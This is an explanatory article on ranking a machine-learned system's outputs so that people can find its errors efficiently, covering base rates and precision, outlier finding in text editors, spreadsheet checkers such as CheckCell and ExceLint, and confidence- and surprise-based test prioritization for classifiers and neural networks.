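# Finding likely errors in machine-learned and data-driven systems: outlier detection, test selection and human attention

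## What does it mean to direct a person's attention to likely errors?

Directing a person's attention to likely errors means using a computation to choose which results they should look at. Systems that learn from data produce far more results than anyone can check, and some of them are wrong. A mail program files thousands of messages, for example, and a language model writes reports with hundreds of factual claims. Software testers, statisticians and interface designers have all worked on this problem under different names, but the underlying arithmetic is the same.

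### An hour and 10,000 messages

Suppose a program sorts 10,000 messages into folders and misfiles about 2% of them, and the mailbox's owner has one hour to check its work. Each filing is an *output*, one thing the system produces that can be right or wrong. The owner is the *oracle*, a software testing term for the person or thing that can judge whether an output is right. A *failure* is an output that the oracle judges wrong. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) also defines failure by the user's judgment. It studies classifiers, programs that give each input one of a fixed set of labels. Often only the user can judge a personal classifier's outputs, because only the user knows where a message should go. The developers can't do this checking in the user's place. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues) points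 out that such an assistant keeps learning from its user after delivery, so its developers never tested the version that needs checking.

Participants in Groce and colleagues' user study judged about 55 newsgroup messages in ten minutes. At that pace, the owner could check roughly 330 messages in an hour. If the owner picked them at random, they would find six or seven of the 200 errors.

Suppose a second program puts a *flag* on some outputs to warn the owner that they may be wrong. If it flags 80% of the misfiled messages and 5% of the correctly filed ones, it flags 160 real errors and 490 messages that were fine (5% of 9,800), or 650 in all. *Recall*, the share of all wrong outputs that are flagged, is 80%. *Precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%. The other 40 errors are among the 9,350 unflagged messages, so about one unflagged message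 in 234 is misfiled, compared with one in 50 of all messages.

The flags are very useful to the owner even with three false alarms for every real error. In an hour, the owner can check about half of them in no particular order and find about 80 errors, compared with six or seven from reading at random. This assumes that the owner recognizes an error on seeing it.

The deal depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are wrong. Here is the same flagger at work on three mailboxes:

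| Errors among 10,000 outputs | Flags on real errors | False flags | Precision | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 400 |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 |
| 20 (0.2%) | 16 | 499 | 3% | 4 |

If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of correct outputs that are flagged anyway, then precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f). When errors are rare, (1 − b)f dominates the denominator. In the mailbox with a 2% base rate, perfect recall would raise precision only from 25% to 29%, while cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of correct outputs would raise it to 62%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, applies the formula to its own detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts are correct, but only 13% of an ensemble's are, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often.

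If the sorting program improves but the flagger stays the same, a smaller share of the flags will be real errors. When the program's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the owner sees 31 false alarms for each real error. The ROC curve, a common laboratory summary, does not show this change because it plots recall against the false-flag rate, and neither depends on how common errors are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier statistical work on this point.

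Intuition is a poor guide to how often a flag is correct, because people tend to neglect how common the problem is in the first place. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the textbook example of mammography. If a test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, does the same calculation for a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Its flags are correct 16% of the time in a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time where half are.

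Many systems also attach a *confidence* to each output, an estimated probability that the output is right. *Calibration* is how closely these estimates match the actual frequency of correct outputs. If they match well, about 900 of every 1,000 messages filed with 90% confidence should be in the right folder. A percentage on a screen may not be a probability, though. Schnell notes that a detector's "98%" could instead be, for example, a percentile within some reference collection or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. Even a score calibrated on a collection that is half AI text may not stay calibrated in a classroom where such text is rare.

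A confidence score can help decide which outputs to check first even if it misstates the absolute chance of error, because sorting a queue requires only that less confident outputs be wrong more often. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 ways of ordering a classifier's inputs. The crudest confidence score, one minus the probability of the top label, did about as well as the more elaborate uncertainty measures, although it has a reputation for understating the absolute chance of a fault. A confidence ranking is hurt by *confident errors*, which are wrong outputs with high confidence, because they go to the back of the queue. Groce and colleagues call these "surprise failures".

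### Where suspicion comes from

A system that flags likely errors relies on a proxy for error, because it can't directly compute which outputs are wrong. If it could, it would correct them. Five proxies are common.

An output is an *outlier* if it differs from most of the others in its set on the features measured, like a phone number with a missing digit in a column of complete ones. Miller and Myers (2001) applied this idea to text editing in *Outlier finding*. An advantage of looking for outliers is that it requires no answer key.

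Low confidence in a label is another reason to suspect an error. A message that scores 45% for "invoices" and 40% for "receipts" is close to the boundary between the two labels, and a small change in wording could have changed its label. Groce and colleagues compare using confidence to asking a program's author which parts of the code are most likely to fail, except that here the author is also software.

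An input may also be unlike the training data. This is easily confused with being an outlier, which means being unlike the other inputs in the same collection. If a third of the mailbox is in Portuguese and the sorter was trained only on English, no Portuguese message stands out in the mailbox, but all of them are unlike the training data. Distance from the training data can also differ from doubt. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy problem of two interlocking crescents of points, where a doubt score flags errors along the line between the crescents but misses points far outside both, and a score for distance from the training data does the reverse.

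Another sign of a likely error is an answer that changes when the checker puts the same question to the system several times, or to a different model. One method in Weiss and Tonella's comparison runs each input through the network 200 times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) classes methods that disturb the model and observe its predictions as a separate family. Checking for disagreement can miss an error if the system gives the same wrong answer every time.

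Lastly, an output may belong to an *error slice*, a group on which the system is known to fail more often than usual. Some US states direct attention this way in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-aid scheme, where caseworkers apply benefit rules and sometimes get the amount wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates review of such cases with a risk model that scores each household on features such as size, income and time since last approval. The model is trained on past cases that auditors had already checked for errors. A high score means that a case resembles cases that went wrong, but it doesn't show where in the file any mistake is.

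These clues require different information. Finding outliers requires only the system's outputs, while finding slices requires a history of checked cases, which a new user of a mail sorter doesn't have. *TopoMap* (2025) notes that the usual neural-network scores for uncertainty and novelty are computed from the model's final-layer probabilities or internal activations, and an outside customer may not have access to either.

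An *omission* is an error in which information is missing. If a food-aid applicant never mentions a second job, comparing the documents in the file will not reveal the missing wages, because the documents are consistent. A group-based score may still put the household near the top of the list, since similar households have concealed income before, but the reviewer who opens the file will find no discrepancy to check. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, this limit keeps AI flags from bringing Massachusetts below the federal error threshold, even when reviewers work through every flag.

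### Neither training nor grading

Two familiar activities also involve choosing outputs for a person to label, and both can pass for error finding.

In *active learning*, the learning system selects the unlabeled items whose labels it would learn most from, and a person labels them. Groce and colleagues contrast this with a user testing a classifier. In testing, the user rather than the classifier starts the process, and items are selected to find as many failures as possible rather than to maximize learning. Active learning should produce a better classifier, whereas testing should show the user where the classifier can be relied on.

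Selecting messages for training and selecting them to find errors can give very different results. Suppose 60 of the 200 misfiled messages are issues of one newsletter. One or two of them might be enough for training, and the remaining effort would be more useful elsewhere, but the owner wants all 60 back in the right folder. Conversely, a correctly filed message of a new kind may be excellent training material but is worthless as an error report.

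Finding errors and choosing data for retraining use some of the same techniques, since low confidence is also a standard selection rule in active learning. But success at one is a poor guide to success at the other, as Weiss and Tonella found when they used the same rankings for both. They measured error finding by the *average percentage of faults detected*, which depends on how early in the queue the errors come. Random order scores about 50%, and a perfect ordering of the 10,000-message example would score 99%. On a standard set of clothing photographs, the simple confidence score reached 86%, but retraining the model on the photographs this score selected raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points more than retraining on randomly selected ones.

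Measuring average accuracy is a different task, for which the owner should check a random sample. If 330 random messages contained seven errors, the owner could estimate the error rate at about 1% to 4%, but some 193 errors would remain unfound. The owner can't estimate the overall error rate from the flagged messages, a quarter of which are wrong, because they were selected for looking wrong. Li and colleagues leave one well-known selection method out of their comparison because it estimates overall accuracy from a representative sample and does not try to expose faults early. Groce and colleagues object that statistical evaluation needs a large set of labeled examples, which ordinary users rarely have beyond the data that trained the classifier.

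SNAP both measures its overall error rate and searches for errors in individual cases. Every month, state auditors reinterview a random sample of households and work out the correct benefit for each. The federal government uses the results to calculate each state's payment error rate. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves from October 2027. The rate doesn't show which of next month's applications contain a mistake, so some states have a second staff member recheck selected cases before any payment goes out. The audits also help with this search, because Chohlas-Wood's risk model is trained on them.

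The advantage of random checking over every targeted method is that it finds each kind of error about as often as that kind occurs, including errors the system makes with high confidence. A method that relies on a clue will miss errors that don't show that clue.

### Whether the ranking is good, and whether it helps

A researcher who has the correct labels can test a ranking of likely errors without involving users. Groce and colleagues did this first. One of their classifiers, trained on 2,000 news stories, mislabeled 3.5% of the remaining stories. In small batches of the outputs it was least confident about, 63% were wrong, which is 18 times that rate.

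Forty-eight participants then tested the rankings. They each had ten minutes per version of the interface to find mistakes among 200 messages, about 30 of which carried the wrong topic. They found 12.2 failures on average with confidence marks on the screen, nearly double the 6.5 they found without any guidance. But the differences between methods were, in the paper's words, "considerably smaller with human subjects". The eighteenfold and twofold figures aren't strictly comparable, since the classifiers differed and the unguided participants were free to choose what to read. Still, participants made about 55 judgments per session, so a perfect ranking, followed in order, would have shown everyone all 30 failures. Some of the 18 they missed were low in the ranking. Participants may have skipped others to check messages they preferred, or looked at them and accepted the wrong topic. We can't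 tell from the averages how many failures were missed for each reason.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation treats flagging an error and correcting it as separate steps. It assumes that a detectable error has an 80% chance of being flagged and that a reviewer who looks at a correctly flagged error has an 80% chance of correcting it. If the reviewer looks at every flag, a detectable error therefore has a 64% chance of being corrected. At those rates, a reviewer in charge of the mailbox with time for all 650 flags would fix 128 of the 200 errors. Of the other 72, 40 would never be flagged and 32 would be flagged but dismissed by the reviewer. The 80% chance of correction is a guess about people, and a better flagger would not prevent those 32 dismissals because the errors were already flagged.

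## How does outlier finding choose suspicious items without knowing the right answers?

Outlier finding compares the items in a set with each other instead of with an answer key. If nine phone numbers in a column end in a group of four digits and one ends in a group of three, that one is suspicious because it differs from the rest.

### Replacing all, or confirming each

Robert Morris and Lorinda Cherry built an early program of this kind, a spell-checker, at Bell Laboratories in 1974. It counted the trigrams (sequences of three letters) in a document and sorted the document's words by how probable their trigrams were. A misspelling like "algorihtm" contains "iht", which hardly any other word has, so the program would list it among the most suspicious words. *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (Miller and Marshall, 2004) reports that the method worked well on technical documents. Such documents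 contain many correct words that a general dictionary lacks.

Find-and-replace commands in text editors pose a similar problem. The usual command lets the user confirm each replacement or make them all at once. Confirming is slow, and when the answer is nearly always Yes, a bored user starts pressing Yes without reading. Replacing everything at once is safe only if the search pattern matches exactly what the user had in mind. Miller and Marshall list some published mistakes that apparently came from one of these two methods. A website that had evidently switched its images from TIFF to JPEG mentioned "arjpgicial turf". A Reuters bulletin called the Indian city of Amritsar "AmriCzar", and the Danish guide to a version of Windows had "stogard" for "standard", because "og" is Danish for "and".

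The risk grows when the editor works out the pattern by itself. *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions* (Miller and Myers, 2001) describes a method in which the user marks a set of records, such as bibliography entries, and edits one of them while the editor makes the equivalent change in the others. The editor has to infer from the user's selection in one record which text corresponds to it in the rest. A wrong guess can be hundreds of lines away, where the user won't see it. Later that year, Miller and Myers added outlier finding to their experimental text editor, LAPIS, so that selections unlike the others would show up in red.

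### Ten phone numbers

The algorithm starts by describing every selected item with yes/no features. Some features combine a relation, such as "just after" or "ending with", with a pattern from the editor's existing library, such as numbers, parts of speech or HTML elements. Others come from the selected text. To find shared openings, for example, the program sorts the items, finds the longest opening shared by each neighboring pair, and keeps it as a feature if at least half of the items begin that way. Miller and Marshall, whose later tool uses substantially the same algorithm, describe both kinds of feature.

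The algorithm then weights each feature by the inverse of its variance, 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of items that have the feature. When all or none of the items have a feature, its variance is zero and the inverse is undefined. The algorithm gives such a feature zero weight, which loses no information because the feature doesn't distinguish between the items.

Suppose the editor has selected ten phone numbers that vary on two features. Nine of them end in four digits, so that feature weighs 1 / (0.9 × 0.1) = 11.1. Six of them come just after "Tel.", so that feature weighs 1 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 4.2. The program takes the median value of each feature, which for yes/no values is the majority answer. The typical number therefore ends in four digits and comes after "Tel." The program ranks every item by its weighted distance from this typical one. With yes/no features, the order is the same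 as if it added up the weights of the features on which the item differs:

| Items | Ends in four digits | Just after "Tel." | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers | yes | yes | 0 |
| 4 numbers | yes | no | 4.2 |
| 1 number | no | yes | 11.1 |

Without weights, the short number would tie with the four that lack "Tel.", because all five differ from the typical number on one feature. Weighting separates them by counting a difference more heavily when more of the numbers share the typical feature. The effect grows with the size of the set. In a list of 100 numbers, a feature that 99 of them share weighs 101, while a feature that splits the list in half still weighs only 4.

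Overlapping features would distort the ranking. Suppose the six numbers after "Tel." are also the only ones in bold and the only ones followed by a comma. If all three features counted, the other four numbers would score 12.5 for a single difference in layout and rank above the short number. To prevent this, the algorithm removes redundant features before ranking.

Some item is always farthest from the median, even in a list with no errors. LAPIS therefore highlights only items whose distance from the median exceeds a threshold. In this example, any threshold between the two scores would highlight the short number but not the other nine.

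So far the program has looked only at what the editor selected. The opposite mistake is to leave out something that belongs in the selection. Miller and Myers's two-sided version looks for these near misses, which are unselected items that resemble the selected ones. It weights features by *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are whether an item has the feature (F) and whether the pattern matched it (M):

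I(M; F) = Σ p(m, f) log₂ [p(m, f) / (p(m) p(f))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. Suppose the ten phone numbers are the matches among 100 lines of text, and "ends in four digits" is true of nine of the ten matches and one of the 90 other lines. The feature then carries 0.34 bits of information about whether a line is a match, out of a possible 0.47. If "starts with a capital letter" is true of half the matches and half the other lines, it carries none. The one unmatched line that ends in four digits is worth checking because it resembles the matches on an informative feature.

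A search for near misses can only find text that is in the document, so it can't find an omission, such as a phone number that nobody typed. Miller and Marshall left this search out of their tool for the time being, and they expected that widening the user's pattern to catch text it missed would give the user significantly more candidates to examine.

### Getting rid of the red

Miller and Myers tested the highlighting on editing tasks in LAPIS, which six users did with highlighting and eight did without it. The clearest result was for one recurring wrong selection, the "Author" mistake, which users corrected in five of eight cases with highlighting and in none of seven without it. On the second task, a larger share of users made an error with highlighting (two of six) than without it (one of eight).

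The abstract reports that outlier finding substantially reduced errors, but the text notes that the sample was too small for statistical significance. The "Author" result is better evidence than that caveat suggests. If highlighting made no difference and the 15 cases were independent, Fisher's exact test gives about a 3% chance of a split this lopsided. But the cases weren't independent, since six people produced eight of them, and this was one of several comparisons. The reversal on the second task could easily be luck, since a split at least that unfavorable to highlighting would occur more than a third of the time if highlighting had no effect. The study makes it plausible that a red mark helps people notice a wrong guess they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

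Highlighting outliers in red also had a side effect in simultaneous editing, where a user corrects a wrong guess by giving the editor another example of what to select. In 16 of 143 selections (11%), users gave another example when the selection was already right, in order to "get rid of the red". The red was meant to draw attention to unusual items, but these users seem to have thought it marked errors. Miller and Myers later redesigned the highlighting. Any display of outliers faces the same difficulty, because an unusual item can be correct and stays unusual after the user has checked it.

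### When the majority is wrong

Outlier finding relies on most items being right, and the ten phone numbers show how quickly it weakens as errors become more common. The feature "ends in four digits" has a weight of 11.1 when one number breaks the pattern, 6.3 when two do, and 4.8 when three do, which is barely more than the 4.2 for lacking "Tel." If seven of the ten numbers are short, the typical number is itself short, and the three correct ones become the suspects. If all ten are short, the feature has zero weight, so the error doesn't affect the ranking.

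Outlier finding therefore misses systematic errors, which programs are prone to make. A person typing a thousand numbers makes scattered slips, each a little different, but a program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake wherever the rule applies. If the 60 newsletter issues that the mail sorter misfiled all went into a folder with 40 genuine receipts, the newsletters would be the majority and the receipts would look odd. Outlier finding is easier in LAPIS, because a pattern that fits most records tends to go wrong on the few that someone formatted differently, and those few look different.

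Comparing new items with old ones known to be right can reveal errors that are too common to stand out as outliers. *Learning the common structure of data* (Lerman and Minton, 2000) does this for *wrappers*, programs that extract data from web pages. Its algorithm learns the usual structure of a field from positive examples alone, and one application is detecting when a wrapper is no longer extracting correct data. Suppose an online shop redesigns its pages and the wrapper starts collecting product codes instead of prices. All of that day's "prices" are wrong in the same way, so none of them is an outlier among the others, but they look nothing like last week's prices. Unlike plain outlier finding, the method needs a stock of correct examples. Ranking a classifier's inputs by their distance from its training data also compares new items with earlier ones.

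Outlier finding also assumes that errors look different on the features the program measures. A missing digit makes a phone number look different, but two swapped digits usually don't, since 555-0124 looks as valid as 555-0142. Miller and Marshall give the example of the word "program", which can mean software or a schedule of events. If someone wants to replace the word in only one of these senses, capital letters, neighboring punctuation and page layout may not be enough to tell the two apart.

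Adding features doesn't reliably help find errors, because with enough features every item is unusual in some respect. A feature is useful only if correct items have similar values for it and wrong items' values differ from those, and nobody can check that without knowing which items are wrong.

### Showing the large groups too

Outlier finding sets aside large groups of similar items to concentrate on the odd ones, while Miller and Marshall's cluster-based find-and-replace shows both. It lists every match to a search pattern and groups those with identical features, with the largest groups first and unique matches last. The user can select a whole group and replace it at once. A mistake that recurs 30 times, which an outlier ranking would treat as normal, appears as one group that the user can accept or reject in a single decision.

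Sixteen people, mostly college students, each did two tasks with this interface and two with a conventional one. When a participant said a task was finished, the experimenters compared the result with the correct one. If it contained errors, they sent the participant back to fix them without saying where they were. The times below are the median times to reach an error-free document, in minutes and seconds. The error rates are the share of first attempts with at least one mistake.

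| Task | Time, conventional | Time, clustered | Errors, conventional | Errors, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand "M" to "Monday" in exam dates only | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Turn "?" back into the right quotation mark or apostrophe | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Remove the asterisk from "figure*" except in certain commands | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Change "labor" to "labour" but leave "elaborate" alone | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

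Even with the conventional tool, people who thought they had finished were often wrong. Clustering helped most on the exam calendar, where the program sorted the 97 M's found by the best search pattern into 11 groups. It helped little on the "labor" task, where 54 matches fell into 44 groups. In the quotation-mark task, users had to read whole sentences to choose the right mark, and the interface made it hard to see where a match was in the document.

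Three differences were significant at the usual threshold. With clusters, people did the calendar task faster and more accurately, but the quotation-mark task more slowly. Miller and Marshall ran eight such tests with seven or eight people per cell, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. In their abstract, they claim only that clustering may improve speed on some tasks "but not accuracy", even though accuracy on the calendar task was one of the significant results. In a separate pilot, 13 users took as long with a plain list of matches in document order as with the conventional tool, and were somewhat faster with the clustered list. That would suggest that the grouping itself helps, not just seeing all the matches together, but none of the pilot's differences were significant.

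Users of the prototypes also got little from the program's explanations. One version described each group by its shared features, in phrases like "just before LowerCaseWord", which users found unreadable. Another showed a confidence rating based on the group's distance from a typical match, which is essentially the outlier score. Users either couldn't explain the rating or thought it was another way of showing the group's size. The final design simply lists the members of each group. Because users opened every group to check it, the designers made the groups open by default.

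### Numbers that matter and formulas that don't match

A wrong number in a spreadsheet often looks ordinary, so a method that assumes errors look different can miss it. *CheckCell* (Barowy, Gochev and Berger, 2014) gives the example of a teacher who types 78 instead of 87 for an exam grade. The column also contains a 77 and a 93, so 78 isn't an extreme value, and a test that flags anything more than two standard deviations from the mean misses it. Yet the typo lowers the student's final grade below the pass mark of 85. Conversely, a wrong number that is far too large does no harm if the spreadsheet uses only the column's minimum.

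CheckCell therefore looks for inputs with an unusual effect on the results. It draws a random sample from a column used in a formula, with repeats allowed and as many values as the original column, then recalculates the formula. It does this about 2,700 times. Any given value is absent from roughly 37% of the samples, which leaves about 1,000 results calculated without it. If the spreadsheet's actual result falls outside the middle 95% of those, CheckCell flags the value. For results in words, such as "Pass" and "Fail", it flags the value if fewer than 5% of the samples without that value produce the actual result. The program then ranks the flagged cells, giving more weight to larger calculations, and shows them to the user one at a time. The user can fix a cell or, if its value is unusual but correct, press a button to mark it as OK and remove it from the list.

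Barowy, Gochev and Berger describe the flagged data as "either very important or wrong", and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. It also skips inputs that no formula uses and, by design, ignores errors that barely change a result.

To test CheckCell, Barowy, Gochev and Berger planted one realistic typo at a time in 61 spreadsheets collected from the web. The typos came from a model of how people mistype, based on 169,112 pieces of text copied by 946 online workers, who got about 5% wrong. The study compared CheckCell, which could flag up to 10% of the cells, with a conventional outlier test that measures each number's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The comparison covers 2,836 runs with numerical data.

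| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision on typos that caused at least half the possible output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckCell | 8.0% | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| Conventional outlier test | 5.9% | 15.8% | 3.7% |

Of the 2,836 typos, CheckCell found 344 and the conventional test found 448, with 205 in common, so neither found the other 2,249. Most of the missed typos were small and changed little. On the typos that did serious damage, CheckCell's flags were right more than five times as often as the conventional test's. CheckCell's true precision may be somewhat higher than measured, because the original spreadsheets probably contained mistakes of their own and the experiment counted flags on those as false alarms. A simulated user corrected every planted error that CheckCell pointed to, so the results measure the ranking and assume that its reader catches every error it points to.

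Formulas suit outlier finding much better than numbers do. Twelve monthly sales totals can all differ, but the formulas that calculate them usually started as copies of one formula. Microsoft Excel already marks formulas that are inconsistent with those in neighboring cells. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) extended the idea to whole sheets, on the principle that people lay out related calculations in rectangles.

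ExceLint converts each formula into the set of steps from its own cell to the cells it refers to. A formula in C10 that sums C5 to C9 refers to the cells five, four, three, two and one rows up. The program adds these steps into a single fingerprint, here 15 rows up and no columns across. A formula in D10 that sums D5 to D9 has the same fingerprint, although its text is different. Formulas that do different things can also share a fingerprint, as C2 + C3 in C10 would also come to 15 rows up, but the method lets the program compare formulas in large sheets quickly.

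The program then divides the sheet into rectangles of matching fingerprints and looks for small changes that would make the layout simpler. It measures simplicity by *entropy*, which is zero when all the cells belong to one region and rises as they split into more. A column of six formulas, one of which differs from the rest, has a normalized entropy of 0.25. Changing the odd one to match lowers the entropy to zero, so ExceLint proposes that as a fix. It gives priority to formulas that are nearly the same as their neighbors, because a large difference usually means someone intended a different calculation.

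On a standard collection of 70 spreadsheets, ExceLint had median precision and recall of 100%, took a median of five seconds per sheet, and beat the best earlier tool, CUSTODES, by a wide margin. These results aren't directly comparable with CheckCell's, which are averages and concern typos in data. A median of 100% means that at least half the spreadsheets had a perfect score on each measure, but the rest could have scored badly. Still, the method's success on copied formulas is unsurprising, because they meet both assumptions of outlier finding unusually well.

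The majority can be wrong. In a real spreadsheet shown by Barowy, Berger and Zorn, the formula in F6 adds up four columns of weekly figures, while the five formulas below it leave out Week 4. ExceLint detects the inconsistency, which is a real error, but judging from the description, the five formulas seem to be the incomplete ones. Entropy would fall to zero whether the one formula were changed to match the five or the five to match the one. ExceLint shows the suspect formula in red and the neighbors it should supposedly match in green, so a user who knows that the total should cover all four weeks can correct the green cells instead.

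## Which of a classifier's outputs should be checked first?

A classifier provides two clues that a plain list of items lacks: its confidence in each label and the examples it learned from. Groce and colleagues used both to decide which outputs a person should check first. Each output consists of an input, the label the classifier gave it and the classifier's confidence in that label. Their goal is to order the outputs so that someone who checks only the first few finds as many failures as possible.

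"The first few" here means 5 to 25. Earlier research on spreadsheets suggested that ordinary users will judge perhaps fewer than ten results, and even scientists rarely find it worthwhile to test more than a few tens. Groce and colleagues also wanted a method that works with any learning algorithm and runs fast enough for a mail program whose classifier may change with every new message. A standard approach in software testing is to choose tests that run as much of the program's code as possible, but this reveals little about a classifier because its behavior comes mostly from numbers it learned from training data.

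### Four messages in three orders

The simplest of their three methods starts with the output that has the lowest confidence.

Another method starts with the message that is least like the training data. It represents each message as a list of word counts and scores it by its average *cosine distance* from all the training messages. The cosine distance between two messages is 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share no words.

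The remaining method looks for messages that lack informative words. It ranks words by *information gain*, the mutual information between a word's presence and the label, which Miller and Myers also used to search for near misses. It then puts the messages with the fewest of the top 20 words first.

These four made-up messages show how the methods differ:

| Message | Assigned folder | Confidence | Average distance | Informative words |
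|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bill marked "paid" | Receipts | 45% | 0.84 | 6 |
| Flight change, in Portuguese | Travel | 70% | 0.99 | 1 |
| "Thanks, see you then" | Invoices | 92% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Monthly electricity invoice | Invoices | 98% | 0.80 | 9 |

If the owner has time to check only one message, each method suggests a different one. Ranking by lowest confidence puts the hotel bill first, ranking by greatest distance puts the flight change first, and ranking by fewest informative words puts the thank-you note first. All three put the electricity invoice last. The thank-you note is clearly in the wrong folder, but it ranks third by confidence because the classifier gave its label 92% confidence.

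Groce and colleagues compared these methods with random selection and with two strategies that users might come up with on their own. One picks typical examples of each label, meaning those closest to the average of all documents that truly have that label. The other picks the documents with the most informative words.

### 2,400 classifiers

The experiments used three text collections: 11,293 newsgroup posts on 20 topics, 5,485 Reuters news stories on eight subjects, and 3,672 e-mails from one Enron employee's 25 folders. On each collection, Groce and colleagues trained classifiers with two common algorithms, naive Bayes and the support vector machine. Training sets ranged from 100 to 2,000 documents in steps of 100, with 20 random sets of each size, which produced 2,400 classifiers, from poor to very accurate. Each method then chose 5 to 25 of the remaining documents, and the collections'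 original labels served as the oracle.

All three methods beat random selection in all six combinations of collection and algorithm. Checking the least confident outputs first worked best in five of them, with distance second. Distance worked best and lowest confidence second for naive Bayes on the Enron e-mails, whose folders ranged from about ten messages to more than 1,000. Looking for missing informative words helped least.

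The confidence order worked almost as well on accurate classifiers as on poor ones, and its advantage over random checking is greatest on the accurate ones. On the accurate news classifier described earlier, 63% of the outputs it selected were failures. At that rate, 25 checks would find about 16 failures, compared with about one for 25 random checks. The number of checks made little difference, although the two best methods became slightly less efficient as it increased.

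These rates may slightly overstate how well the confidence order finds errors. A document that fits two topics is likely to get low confidence, and its original label is more likely to be debatable. The experiment would count some of these documents as failures even though a user might accept the classifier's label.

Choosing typical examples or those with the most informative words usually did no better than random selection, and sometimes did significantly worse, because even a poor classifier gets these documents right. An e-mail containing "invoice", "amount due" and "payment terms" closely resembles the training examples for "invoices", so checking it will almost always confirm the label. Someone who tests a mail sorter on a few obvious cases may therefore overestimate its accuracy.

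### Sixteen failures or one?

A high failure rate would be less impressive if all the failures had the same cause. If the top 25 messages were all issues of one misfiled newsletter, the owner would find only one problem by checking all 25.

It is hard to tell when two failures of a classifier have the same cause. A fault in ordinary software is a mistake at some place in the code, but what counts as one fault in a classifier depends on how the user can fix it, which might be by adding training examples, changing the weight of a word or writing a rule. Groce and colleagues assumed that failures on similar documents probably share a fault. To test this, they added failing documents to the training set with the correct labels, retrained the classifier and looked at what else changed. Documents similar to the added ones were about twice as likely as random documents to go from a wrong label to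 a right one.

They then repeated the selection experiments, keeping only the highest-ranked document from each group of similar ones, so the methods had to select from further down their lists. The failure rates among documents selected by the two best methods fell moderately at worst and sometimes rose slightly, so repeated discoveries of the same fault don't explain these methods' success.

### From words to neurons

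When software testers turned to neural networks, many reused the idea of coverage. *Neuron coverage* measures how many of a network's units become active when it processes a set of inputs. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, showed why this is a poor way to order inputs. In one version of the measure, 22 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits achieved the same coverage as the whole set. The other 9,978 images could not increase coverage, so it gave no reason to check one of them before another.

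Feng and colleagues proposed a score based only on the probabilities the network assigns to the labels:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is the *Gini impurity*, the chance that two labels drawn at random according to those probabilities will differ. Their own example has four inputs and three possible labels:

| Probabilities of the three labels | Gini score | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |
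| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |

Sorting by the highest probability alone, the older confidence method, gives the same order. The two methods always agree when there are only two labels, but they can differ when there are three. For example, the Gini score puts an input with probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 ahead of one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while the confidence method puts it behind because its top probability is higher.

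Feng and colleagues measured each order by the average percentage of faults detected, rescaled so that a perfect order gets 1. On the digits, the Gini order got 0.984. The best coverage order got 0.658, and some coverage orders did worse than a random one. But coverage was a weak baseline, and the study didn't compare the Gini score with plain confidence. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* includes that comparison for 14 combinations of dataset and network. On a similar scale, the results of ordering by the Gini score and by confidence never differed by more than 0.001.

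Distance from the training data also has a neural version. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compared inputs by their *activation traces*, the lists of values that a network's neurons take when it processes them. An input is surprising if its trace is unlike those of the training examples. They defined two measures:

- *Likelihood-based surprise* is −log f(x), where f(x) is the estimated density of training traces around the trace of the new input x. For a classifier, the estimate uses only training examples with the label the network gave x.
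- *Distance-based surprise* is a / b. Here a is the distance from x to the nearest training example with the same label, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one with a different label.

Later work sometimes uses a slightly different ratio under the same name. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) measures b from the new input instead of from its neighbor. For example, if traces are points on a line, the nearest example of the same label might be at 0 and the nearest example of another label at 5. New inputs at 2 and −2 then both score 2/5 = 0.4 on the original measure, although only the input at 2 lies between the two examples. On the newer measure they score 2/3 = 0.67 and 2/7 = 0.29, so the input at 2 ranks first.

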